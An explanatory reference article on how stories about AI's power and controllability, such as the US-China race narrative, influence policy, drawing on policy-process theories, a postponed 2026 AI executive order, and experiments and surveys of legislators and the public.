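# How stories about a technology's power and controllability shape policy

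## What are stories about a technology's power and controllability?

Governments often have to decide about a new technology before anyone can measure its effects. They then rely on stories about how much the technology matters, who stands to gain or suffer, and whether anyone can control it. On 21 May 2026, President Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on artificial intelligence (AI) because he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). The order would have set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government their most advanced models before release (Gold and Holmes, 2026, *White House postpones executive order on AI*).

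### Narratives and frames

A narrative, or story, is an account with actors, a sequence of events and a lesson. It tells policymakers what the problem is and who should act. Trump's short remark has two actors (the United States and China), a sequence (America has pulled ahead and could fall back) and a lesson (do nothing that slows the companies down). Political scientists analyze such accounts using the Narrative Policy Framework. *A Brief Introduction to the Narrative Policy Framework* (Jones, McBeth and Shanahan, 2022) lists the usual elements of a narrative as a setting, characters, a plot and a moral. The characters are typically victims, villains and heroes, and the moral is typically a policy solution or a call to action. Researchers in this tradition require only one character and some reference to a policy, which still excludes a table of growth forecasts. The stricter definition,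 with a sequence and a lesson, is more useful for studying decisions because a minister can act on the lesson.

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first, such as economic gain, ethics or rivalry with another state. In a widely used definition, the communication scholar Robert Entman wrote that framing means picking out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more prominent, so as to promote a particular diagnosis or remedy (reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*). An official could present the postponed order under a cybersecurity frame (banks need time to patch their software before criminals get new hacking tools) or a rivalry frame (each week of review gives Beijing time to catch up), and both messages might be accurate. Particular frames tend to appear with particular stories. Jones and colleagues describe an analysis of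 more than 5,000 local news articles on hydraulic fracturing, in which the portrayal of characters and solutions varied substantially with the frame.

### Power, racing and security

Perceived power is how much a decision-maker believes a technology will change wealth, security or military strength. This belief can be right or wrong. In April 2026, for example, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged bank chiefs to prepare for a new model from the AI company Anthropic, which he called "very powerful", as Binkley and O'Brien noted. He was judging a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, and outsiders could at least test his judgement.

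Claims about future AI systems depend more on belief than claims about current ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI a little more strictly, as AI that matches the most competent humans. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. It also cites sceptics who expect procurement and production to hold back even brilliant ideas. A minister can therefore find expert support for very different views of how powerful AI will be.

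In the strongest stories about a technology's power, it gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Someone who believes such a lead is possible has a motive to race, that is, to speed up development and accept more risk to get ahead of a rival. The rival may then feel threatened and speed up too. This is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safer make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Rendall and colleagues argue that the mere possibility of world dominance through superintelligence could trigger a security dilemma.

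Racing in this sense is broader than an arms race. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars mostly avoid the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a specific weapon. They accept, though, that the wider competition could include an arms race in military applications. A race also differs from talk of a race, since politicians can describe a race that isn't happening and two laboratories can race without saying so. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assesses the risks of the race narrative alongside those of an actual race.

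Some stories go further and present a technology as a matter of survival. Securitisation is presenting an issue as a threat to survival to an audience that accepts the claim, so that exceptional measures become legitimate. Threat inflation is describing a danger as greater than the evidence at the time supports, so an inflated warning can still come true. An attention hazard is the risk that pointing out a danger draws people to the dangerous thing. For example, a general who reads that a technology could destroy his country may conclude that his country should get it first.

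### Three meanings of control

People who argue about whether a technology is controllable are often arguing about different things. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes even writers who discuss loss of control at length for not first establishing what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. Asking who has control separates three beliefs.

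Controllability of operation is the belief that operators can make the technology do what they intend. A driver who presses the brake expects the car to stop.

Controllability of possession is the belief that a technology's owner can keep others from getting it. The belief can be wrong, as when an apprentice takes a bakery's secret recipe to a competitor.

Controllability of direction is the belief that somebody can steer or stop the technology's development. Parents who agree that no child in the class will get a smartphone before fourteen hold this belief, and they are right only as long as nearly all of them keep the agreement.

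A person can hold one of these beliefs and reject another. For example, a driver who trusts her brakes may still lock her car against thieves. The combinations matter more with AI. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage could make any lead short-lived. This view treats AI as very powerful but doubts that its possession can be controlled. Rendall and colleagues fear that humanity could lose control of superintelligence, which is a doubt about operation. Yet they ask the United States to pursue co-operative safety efforts and avoid provoking a race, which makes sense only if governments have some control of direction. Similarly, when an aviation authority grounds an aircraft that pilots cannot fly safely, it still has control of direction even though control of operation has failed. Chin and colleagues make the general point that losing control at a lower level need not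 mean losing it at a higher one.

Ordinary speech blurs these distinctions. Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* quotes Trump as saying of AI in July 2025, "We can't stop it." He could have meant that stopping AI is impossible, which would express disbelief that people can direct it, or that America must not stop it, which would imply that America could. The rest of the remark, a complaint about "foolish rules", suggests the second reading but does not settle the question.

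### Four combinations of belief

Putting perceived power and perceived control together gives four combinations, each with a policy that seems to follow from it.

| | High perceived control | Low perceived control |
|---|---|---|
| **High perceived power** | Race for it, or hoard it | Restrain it, or ban it |
| **Low perceived power** | Promote it with ordinary rules | Neglect it, or leave it to consumer protection |

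The grid is original to this reference, and later sections test it against cases. Senator Ted Cruz's view belongs in the top left. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him as saying that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation" and spare developers European-style rules. The view of Rendall and colleagues belongs in the top right. In the bottom row, accounting software is useful and controllable, so tax, contract and competition law are enough. A toy drone that drifts into a neighbour's garden is poorly controlled, but a product recall or a refund is enough to deal with it.

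The grid's main weakness is that its columns combine beliefs about three kinds of control, namely operation, direction and possession. Restraint appeals most to someone who doubts that people can operate a technology safely but trusts that they can direct its development. Without that trust, a ban looks futile. An official who thinks a dangerous technology will arrive whatever anyone does may well prefer that his own country reach it first, so a low opinion of control can put him in the racing cell. Doubt about possession has a less predictable effect. It makes winning the race less valuable, because the technology will leak, but the response could just as well be tighter secrecy as a slower pace. Anyone using the grid therefore has to specify which kind of control they mean.

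### Did the story change the decision?

A story can shape a decision, or it can merely justify one that leaders have already made. *Showing Ideas as Causes* (Parsons, 2002), a study of French policy in the early years of European integration, describes this problem with beliefs, which sometimes guide action and sometimes only rationalise strategies that people chose for other reasons. A story shaped a decision if the government would have acted differently without it, given the same rivals, budgets and lobbyists.

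Jacobs (2013), in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, lists three things an investigator has to show to establish that an idea influenced a decision: that the decision-makers held the idea, that it shaped this particular choice, and that they did not hold it simply because of their material circumstances at the time. All three are hard to show. Politicians have good reasons to cite the public interest and keep quiet about their careers, even years later in memoirs and interviews. Much of the influence happens inside people's heads, where historians can't observe it. And people's ideas tend to match their interests. Jacobs gives the example of the US Congress, where members who take conservative stances on social issues are more likely both to hold conservative views sincerely and to represent conservative districts, so either fact could explain their votes. Similarly, an adviser with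 shares in AI companies may sincerely believe the race story and also profit from it.

Researchers bring four kinds of evidence to the question: experiments, archives, text analysis and comparison of cases.

Experiments randomly assign people different versions of a story and compare their responses, so researchers can attribute any difference to the story, at least for those people and that text. They cannot show that a cabinet would react in the same way, and a shift in participants' opinions may not change their behaviour. Jones and colleagues summarise one survey experiment in which frightening stories about COVID-19 were more salient than hopeful ones, but neither kind affected how likely respondents were to follow official health guidance. Another experiment, on climate change, found that much of a story's persuasiveness depended on who told it. Testing a story about a technology race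 in an anonymous paragraph may therefore reveal little about how people would respond if a president told it.

Archives provide evidence closer to the people who decide. Minutes, drafts and letters can show whether a story came before a decision, and so whether it could have caused it. They can also show officials using the story in private. But officials need to persuade colleagues as well as voters, so private memos may not be candid, and Jacobs warns that political incentives affect what people write down and keep. He advises looking well beyond the moment of choice, at how information and people moved between institutions over the years before. Most files on recent AI decisions are still closed, so researchers have to rely on reporters' anonymous sources instead.

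Researchers can use text analysis to establish who told which story, when, and under which frame across thousands of speeches or articles. This is good evidence of a story's spread and timing but poor evidence of its influence, because a word count cannot show that anyone believed the words. For example, the study of hydraulic fracturing shows how newspapers told the story, but not what any state legislature did as a result.

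Researchers can compare governments, or technologies, in similar circumstances but with different stories attached. If the policies differ, the story may be the reason. Parsons is wary of comparing countries, which are rarely alike enough to rule out some unnoticed difference. Jacobs (2011), in *Process Tracing and Ideational Theories*, thinks that ideas pose particularly severe problems for correlational work, whether it covers a few cases or very many. Parsons proposes comparing close colleagues instead. He imagines two French diplomats in the same office in 1950, with similar backgrounds and party sympathies. One insists on a supranational federation with Germany, the other on an informal partnership with Britain. They face the same outside pressures, so their disagreement must come from something else. Even then, the investigator has to show that the leader had a real choice, with more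 than one option able to win enough support.

The case of the postponed order would be hard to settle by any of these methods. Trump cited the lead over China as his reason. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) relays reports that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, phoned that morning to argue against the order, and one source's view that Trump "just hates regulation". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) adds that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Treasury Secretary Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, so insiders did disagree, but he and Sacks were not colleagues in the same position. Twelve days later Trump signed a text that *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) called "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*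 (2026), an analysis by the government-relations firm BGR, identifies two notable changes, one of which cut the government's early access from a maximum of 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had pushed for 14. Trump might have made that change because he worried about losing the lead or because he was compromising with the companies.

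## How does such a story reach a policy decision?

A claim about a technology usually passes through several people and organizations before it affects a decision. A scientist, company or agency makes the claim, and journalists, advisers and think tanks repeat it. Many claims get press coverage and go no further. When one does, officials come to see what it describes as a problem, somebody offers them a solution, and a version of the claim ends up in a budget, a law or a military doctrine.

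A US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 illustrates the early steps. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, warned senators about the dangers of AGI. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, told the same hearing that "we're not that close to artificial general intelligence". The senators heard these two incompatible accounts of AI's power from people who knew far more about it than they did. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) connects the hearing with a wave of alarmed media coverage and an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. The letter came out eight weeks before the hearing, not six days after it as the paper states, so the alarm was already public when the senators met.

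### From a claim to a problem

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how issues reach a policy decision. His 1984 book, based on US health and transport policy, divides policymaking into three "streams": problems that have caught officials' attention, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. Policy changes markedly when the three come together during a short "window of opportunity". DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that Kingdon designed the framework for problems that people can think about in more than one way.

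Policymakers attend to only a tiny fraction of problems, according to Cairney and Jones (2016) in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*. A crisis or accident can help a problem get noticed, but Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, cites research showing that such events do not automatically open a window for policy change. Whether they do depends on whether the public already cares, the causes are clear and organised groups are ready to act. Some people, whom researchers call problem brokers, specialise in getting a condition recognised as a public problem. They use knowledge, values and emotion to do this, and leave the remedy to others.

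The Narrative Policy Framework describes how a claim gains a setting, characters, a plot and a moral on its way to a policy decision. The forecast that AGI will arrive within ten years has no characters, and an official can't do much with it. If the story adds a public that could get hurt, a careless company that would cause the harm and a regulator who could step in, the moral is to supervise the company. The same forecast leads to the moral of building faster when a foreign government replaces the company and a national laboratory replaces the regulator.

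Jones and colleagues assume that people reason mainly in stories and that policy depends on how people perceive reality, but they acknowledge that researchers usually don't test these assumptions. Audiences also bring their own beliefs, which makes it hard to predict who will find a story convincing. For example, Jones and colleagues expect American conservatives and liberals to draw opposite conclusions about COVID-19 vaccines from the same neutral account. Experiments on decision-makers, such as one on American state legislators, can reveal more about a story's influence than counting the stories in circulation.

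The frame also affects whether public interest in a technology reaches lawmakers. Signé describes a 2024 study by the political scientist Daniel Schiff, which found that discussion of AI on social media influenced the agenda in Congress when it was about economics but not when it was about ethics, even though lawmakers were themselves paying more attention to ethics. Signé suggests that lawmakers may notice the public mainly when its concerns match their existing priorities.

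### From a problem to a ready solution

Attention shifts quickly but workable proposals take years to develop, so the solution often comes before the problem. In Kingdon's account, specialists propose ideas, criticise them and recombine them until colleagues find them feasible, affordable and acceptable. Policy entrepreneurs, who may be lobbyists, academics or analysts, then look for a problem to attach their favourite proposal to. Cairney and Jones call this "solutions chasing problems". *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2018), published in Policy & Politics, advises having the solution ready and telling a good story instead of bombarding policymakers with evidence. Kingdon compared entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a big wave, because they can use an opportunity but rarely create one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that most windows for major change close before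 anyone has used them.

A popular story without a ready solution can therefore fail to change policy. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. Officials wrote about ethics remarkably often, but the events and figures they used to show that AI mattered were overwhelmingly economic and geopolitical. Most of their proposals were conventional: more research funding, better data access, a larger skilled workforce, and responses to military uses.

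Ethical concerns had more influence on policy when they came with a practical remedy. Privacy, for example, has plausible technical fixes, while reducing inequality might require changes that few in Washington would accept. Officials often justified even trustworthy AI as a way to get more consumers to use AI. Schiff presents these explanations as preliminary. The documents also predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of how the American AI agenda began than of what it is now.

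After a proposal reaches the agenda, policymakers still have to decide on it. Signé describes later versions of Kingdon's theory that separate agenda-setting from decision-making, partly because different people dominate each stage. Specialists and entrepreneurs may win a commitment to act, but then party leaders, coalition-builders and veto holders bargain over the text. The 2026 executive order on frontier models seems to have followed this pattern. A story about dangerous new models can help explain why there was an order, but not why the signed text gave the government less early access than the draft did.

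Kingdon's framework is perhaps too easy to apply, because with hindsight almost any decision looks like a meeting of a problem, a policy and a willing politician. Cairney and Jones cite a review that identified 311 applications of the theory published since 2000 and found that most articles it inspired used it superficially. They read 41 articles themselves, mostly from an expert's list of good examples, and found only a few that were theoretically sophisticated. A prediction made before the window opened would be much better evidence. Signé reports that Cairney and Zahariadis have proposed measurable indicators for each stream, which would at least make such predictions possible.

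### From a promise to a requirement

Kingdon's theory centres on a moment of choice, whereas sociologists who study expectations look at how a commitment can build up slowly, without anyone making one big decision. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argues that promises turn into requirements. For example, a researcher says a new device could be useful, and a funder sets aside money to find out. To spend the money, the researcher has to specify what the device should do, so a vague hope becomes a list of targets. Rivals see the targets and adopt them for fear of falling behind. By then, anyone who doubts the original promise has to argue against a running programme. One of Van Lente's own cases is the worldwide race for high-definition television.

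Nerlich (2017) writes that portraying the future in a certain way prompts actions in the present, such as investments, that help bring that future about. Belsunces Gonçalves gives the example of Stargate, a $500 billion AI project backed by large technology companies and endorsed by President Trump. Its supporters justify it by the need to stay competitive. Once companies build on that scale, an energy department has to plan for the extra electricity demand, whatever its officials think of AGI.

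A metaphor can similarly become fixed in military doctrine. For over a decade the US military treated the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by Matthijs Maas, this framing expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command.

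Scholars may overestimate how often promises become requirements, because promises that attracted large programmes leave far more documents than those everybody forgot. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars founded in 2002, also notes that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to the eventual outcome. Sometimes a promise becomes a requirement because the technology works, and a government that orders a device after successful trials may be responding to the trials rather than to the promise.

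### Analogies and the options people consider

People tend to compare unfamiliar things with things they know. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied this habit in American decisions about Vietnam in 1965. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers argued over which earlier crisis Vietnam resembled. Those who thought of Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, concluded that America had to stand firm. Those who thought of Korea agreed, but also remembered that China had entered that war after American troops advanced north. George Ball, a senior diplomat, thought of the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 and wanted to withdraw. The Rockefeller Foundation has since used this episode to introduce a discussion of AI metaphors.

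Khong argues that an analogy helps decision-makers define a situation, judge the stakes and find a possible remedy. It also helps them assess whether each option would work, whether it would be morally right and what could go wrong. In his view, the Korean analogy best explains why Johnson chose gradual bombing and ground troops over withdrawal or an all-out attack on North Vietnam. The Munich analogy could explain why Johnson fought, but not why he limited the war.

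The Institute for Law & AI review lists 55 analogies for AI and describes five points at which analogies matter: what engineers try to build, which effects academics study, which issues reach the agenda, how policymakers frame them, and how legislators and judges respond. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* introduces Maas's work with the question of whether AI is a "critical strategic asset" or a "generally enabling technology". The Institute's list gives nuclear weapons as the example of a strategic asset and electricity as an example of an enabling technology.

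According to the review, the comparison with nuclear weapons emphasises geopolitical effects, development races between states and global proliferation, while the comparison with electricity emphasises use across many industries, ubiquity and effects on inequality. The review does not prescribe a policy for either comparison, but it is easy to infer from these emphases which policies would follow.

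Two officials may read the same technical briefing on AI and favor different policies because they compare AI to different technologies. An official who thinks of AI as a nuclear weapon will want a monopoly or, failing that, non-proliferation. To her, advanced chips resemble enriched uranium, so she restricts their export, and she thinks a company that lets anyone download its best model is reckless. An official who thinks of AI as electricity wants it to spread widely. He worries about farms and clinics that don't have it yet, is glad to sell chips abroad, and sees the downloadable model as a public service.

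They also have different beliefs about control. The first official believes in control of possession, and the second has little reason to seek it. But both comparisons make it easy to take control of operation for granted, because a bomb normally goes off only when its owners intend it to and engineers can send current where they want it. Officials who argue only about these two comparisons could easily forget to ask whether operators can make AI do what they intend. Someone who thinks of AI as an alien or a black box, which are also on the list, would probably ask much sooner.

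Wording alone may not change many minds. The Institute for Law & AI review cites a 2011 study that described crime to participants as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read about a virus put more emphasis on public-health measures, but most still preferred law and order. Vivid language has limits in campaigning too. Activists who stressed gruesome injuries gained support for bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, but had less success with "killer robots".

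### Why uncertainty gives the tellers influence

Officials have more need to trust a forecaster when they can't test the forecast. Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation in a future so distant and undefined that almost nobody can check them today. Ordinary hype is short-lived, since buyers of a new phone, for example, know within a week if it disappoints.

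The paper identifies nine kinds of uncertainty about AGI. Four concern the technology: what counts as AGI, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics.

Each of these gives promoters some flexibility. On timing, for example, Altman spoke in September 2024 of reaching superintelligence in "a few thousand days". A month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or much later. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that such forecasts make AGI seem close enough to justify investment and light regulation now, but distant enough for its promoters to avoid accountability. Even the definition is negotiable, since OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI by profits of at least $100 billion.

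Governments need people to interpret these stories, and those best placed to do so often have a stake in what governments conclude. They testify at hearings, propose safety frameworks and sign open letters. Schiff found a similar dependence in the federal documents. They called for public participation almost everywhere, but their concrete recommendations mostly named industry or government experts. Sometimes the same person warns of a problem and offers a solution. Altman, who warns about AGI, also co-founded Worldcoin, which presents itself as an identity and financial system for the age of AI.

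The deep hype paper is a theoretical reading of public statements, and Belsunces Gonçalves does not show that a vague forecast changed any policymaker's mind. Belsunces Gonçalves also treats AGI as technically infeasible, but whether it is feasible is one of the main things experts disagree about. If the forecasts turn out to be roughly right, hype is the wrong word for them. Some of the forecasts also include dates, so they are easier to check than the theory suggests.

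A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. Officials who can't judge a forecast have to judge the forecaster, which gives an advantage to people with money, credentials and access, whether their forecasts are accurate or exaggerated. This can also help people who play down a danger. Belsunces Gonçalves mentions the corporations and think tanks that manufactured doubt about tobacco and climate change to delay regulation.

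### Do interests choose the story?

A sceptic would say that companies, ministries and politicians first decide what they want and then pick whichever story will get it for them. There is some support for this. Signé reports an argument by Khanal and colleagues that large technology companies have become "super policy entrepreneurs", who promote some problems over others, offer their own platforms as solutions, and pay for lobbying and research. Making Science Public (2024) quotes a critic who thinks nuclear-style regulation won't stop people from building powerful AI, "but it will protect tech companies from competition". AI companies that lobby against regulation by pointing to China may also be choosing the story that suits them.

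The objection's main weakness is that interests depend partly on beliefs. A finance minister may want growth above all else, but he still has to decide whether to spend the money on AI or on railways. For that he needs some view of how powerful AI will be, and if he can't measure that, he has to rely on somebody's story. The objection is stronger for a company that already knows which rule would hurt its sales.

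The same evidence often fits both explanations. Officials wrote a lot about ethics and did less about it, which is what the sceptic would expect if business interests were in charge. Kingdon would expect it too, because many ethical concerns had no feasible solution attached. A researcher could test the two explanations by looking for ethical proposals that were cheap and technically ready but that powerful companies opposed. If these kept failing, business interests would be the better explanation. If they passed about as often as other feasible proposals, the lack of feasible solutions would be the better explanation.

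Another way to test whether a company believes its own story is to see whether the story changes when its interests do. Suppose a company that sells access to its models warns that giving models away would spread dangerous capabilities, then starts giving its own away. If it stops issuing the warnings within a few months, and no new evidence about the danger has appeared, it was probably issuing them because they served its interests. If it keeps repeating them even though they now hurt its interests, its managers probably believe them.

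The details of a decision can also help show whether a story influenced it. Khong's argument about Korea is persuasive because many strategies would have served America's interest in defeating communism, but the analogy fits the one Johnson chose. Such evidence would be especially strong if officials used a story against the people who told it. A company that compares its product to a nuclear weapon may be hoping for government contracts and protection from rivals. If officials cite the comparison when they send in inspectors whom the company lobbied to keep out, the company's interests can't explain the decision, although their ministry's interests still might.

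## What do experiments and surveys show?

Most experiments on the effects of stories recruit members of the public, but in late 2021 two political scientists at Purdue University ran one on all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States.

### Emails to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested whether stories about AI interest legislators as much as expert information does. Working with a non-partisan AI think tank, they sent each legislator's office one of six emails at random. Each email contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as the control, only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each type had two versions, one framed around economic and technological competition and the other around ethics. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Schiff and Schiff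 mention a story about growing competition between the United States and China, and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

All the emails invited legislators to a webinar that December. The researchers counted clicks on the fact sheet or story, clicks to register, and attendance. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers registered the study in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

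These are relative increases, and the published summaries don't give the share of control offices that engaged. If it was 3 in 100, a story led one more office per hundred to engage, and if it was 10 in 100, three or four more. Either would be a good result for an email, but most offices would still have ignored it. The share was probably low. The same researchers and a colleague invited 7,355 legislators to fill in a survey that winter, and 129 offices, or about 2%, did so (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, *How New Issues Become Polarized*). Clicking a link takes less effort than answering a survey, so the response to the emails may have been somewhat higher.

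The safer conclusion is that stories and expert information both did better than a bland introduction. The figures don't show that stories work better than expert information. If 10% of control offices engaged and the researchers split the offices evenly, with about 2,450 for each strategy, the gap between stories and expert information would be 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about one point. A gap that small could easily be chance.

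The frame made no detectable difference. Legislators of both parties engaged as much with the emails about ethics as with those about competing with China, which surprised the researchers because so much official discussion treats AI as a tool of innovation. State legislators can restrict how their own state's police use facial recognition but can do little about China, so a member of Congress on a defence committee might well respond differently. Equal interest also doesn't guarantee equal action, as Schiff found with ethics in the federal documents on AI.

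Offices in states with little experience of AI policy engaged more than others with both stories and expert information. This fits the idea that people rely more on outside accounts when an issue is new to them, but it doesn't suggest that newcomers are especially susceptible to stories.

### From attention to agreement

*The Limits of Lobbying* (2023) reports four field experiments that measured something closer to a decision than clicking a link, which doesn't commit a legislator to anything. The researchers worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and used two public measures of legislators' positions. They found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed anyone's position. Expert information could therefore draw more clicks, as it did in 2021, without changing any votes. Stories might have more effect on votes, but clicks are not evidence of that.

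*When tried and true advocacy strategies backfire* (2021) examined how state legislators responded to messages about public investment in good childcare. The researchers had expected stories to increase legislators' support, but found that they could reduce it.

Whose story it is may also matter. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes trials in which researchers emailed legislators a fact sheet about substance use. When senders wrote about their own experience, or about why they studied the subject, recipients clicked on the fact sheet more often than when the email had no story. In later trials, when senders told somebody else's story, recipients opened the emails, answered them and clicked less often.

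This can't be a general rule, because the think tank's email about Robert Williams also told someone else's story, and the story emails still raised engagement. But it is a reason to expect legislators to pay more attention to an engineer who describes what went wrong with her own system than to a lobbyist who retells her story.

### Warnings about an arms race

None of these studies tested whether stories about rivalry make people want to race. One early experiment did, though with members of the public. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University, surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 and reported the experiment in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their 2019 report.

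All the participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The control group read nothing else. Each of the other three groups read a short news article:

- One article said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council, which advises the president.
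- One said that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- One gave the same warning about war, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

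Only the article quoting Musk had a detectable effect. Its readers were less supportive of increasing investment in military AI. The call to stay ahead of China didn't increase support for investment, and none of the articles detectably increased support for cooperation.

The size of the effect is unclear. GovAI states that agreement with the investment statement fell "by 27%", which could mean a relative fall or a very large fall of 27 percentage points. For this experiment, GovAI's *Appendix C* reports only how many people didn't answer and how closely the two answers were related. Elsewhere the appendix gives experimental effects in points on the answer scale, so the 27% may be a modest fall of 0.27 points.

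There are also reasons to doubt that the effect is real. The articles quoting Musk and Hawking gave nearly the same warning, yet only Musk's appeared to work. Perhaps participants trusted Musk more on this subject, or perhaps Hawking's appeal to common humanity weakened the warning. The result could also be due to chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and even if no article had any effect, the probability that at least one comparison would look significant at the usual 5% level is roughly one in four.

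The failure of the call to stay ahead is also hard to interpret, because the control group had already read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment tested whether an official's endorsement added anything to a story everyone had just read, not whether the story itself had an effect. The result is evidence against the idea that any mention of China makes Americans want to spend more, but not against the idea that the race story had already made them want to.

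In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, headlines about catastrophic AI made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about AI's immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case (Hoes and Gilardi, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). These results count against the criticism, often made, that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from the harm it does now. Distraction could still be a problem in a legislature that has room for only one AI bill and has to choose which risks to address.

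### Leading China, and at what price

Most Americans say they want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 people that spring. When asked to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, 37% of them answered 10 and 72% gave at least 6. Ratings of concern about China becoming the leader were almost identical, at 38% and 72%. RAND, a research institute that does a lot of work for the US government, initiated the study itself and paid for it from operating income and donations.

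RAND concludes from two questions that the public appears to see winning the race as a top national priority. The questions can't show that, because they didn't ask people to rank AI against healthcare or inflation or mention any downsides. Someone who gives American leadership a 10 may still want every new model to go through a year of safety tests first.

The statements in the GovAI experiment did mention downsides, and people on average weakly agreed with both statements. Among those who favoured cooperation with China, 29% also favoured more investment in military AI. Across the whole sample, the two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Many people apparently see no need to choose between staying ahead and cooperating on safety. A politician could therefore cite public opinion in support of either policy, depending on which question the pollster asked.

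People's stated views of Chinese technology also differ from their use of it. RAND points out that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's app stores after its release in January 2025, and that a third of American adults report using TikTok. However, the people who downloaded DeepSeek may not be the ones who answered 10.

In RAND's survey, people who said they knew more about AI rated American leadership in it as more important, even after RAND controlled for age, sex and education. But they were no more worried about Chinese leadership than people who said they knew less. RAND infers that this worry comes from views about China in general and has little to do with AI. If so, a story that exaggerates AI's power might make people care more about American leadership in AI without making them more afraid of China. The link with familiarity is only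 a correlation, though. People who are enthusiastic about AI may both read more about it and care more about leading in it.

Beliefs about the rival's strength matter too. In 2018, GovAI asked each respondent to rate either American or Chinese AI research against that of other industrialised countries. For the United States, 10% said it was the best in the world and 36% said above average, compared with 7% and 45% for China. By most measures, the two countries led the world. On average, respondents rated China slightly higher, although one analyst had put its AI capability at about half of America's. GovAI suggests that media stories about China catching up may explain the ratings, but didn't test this.

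### Does Congress follow the public?

Public opinion affects policy only if lawmakers respond to it. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) provides evidence that Congress follows social media on AI's economics but not on its ethics. Schiff collected almost 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI from members of the public and 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to identify three frames: innovation (growth, productivity and jobs), ethics, and competition with other countries. He then checked whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did.

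The table shows how the number of congressional tweets changed when the public tweeted one standard deviation more in the same week. The p-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong if none existed.

| Frame | Usual tweets by Congress per week | Extra tweets | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
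| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The link for competition, like the one for ethics, is not statistically significant. A second model, which included New York Times coverage and tested for delayed effects, produced similar results. In that model, the public's tweets explained 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

The contrast between innovation and ethics is weaker than it looks. The p-values imply a standard error of nearly 0.2 tweets a week for both estimates, so the difference between 0.46 and 0.26 could easily be chance. Although the study provides some evidence that lawmakers respond to the public on innovation, it provides little evidence that they ignore it on ethics. Schiff notes that some of the ethics results came close to significance.

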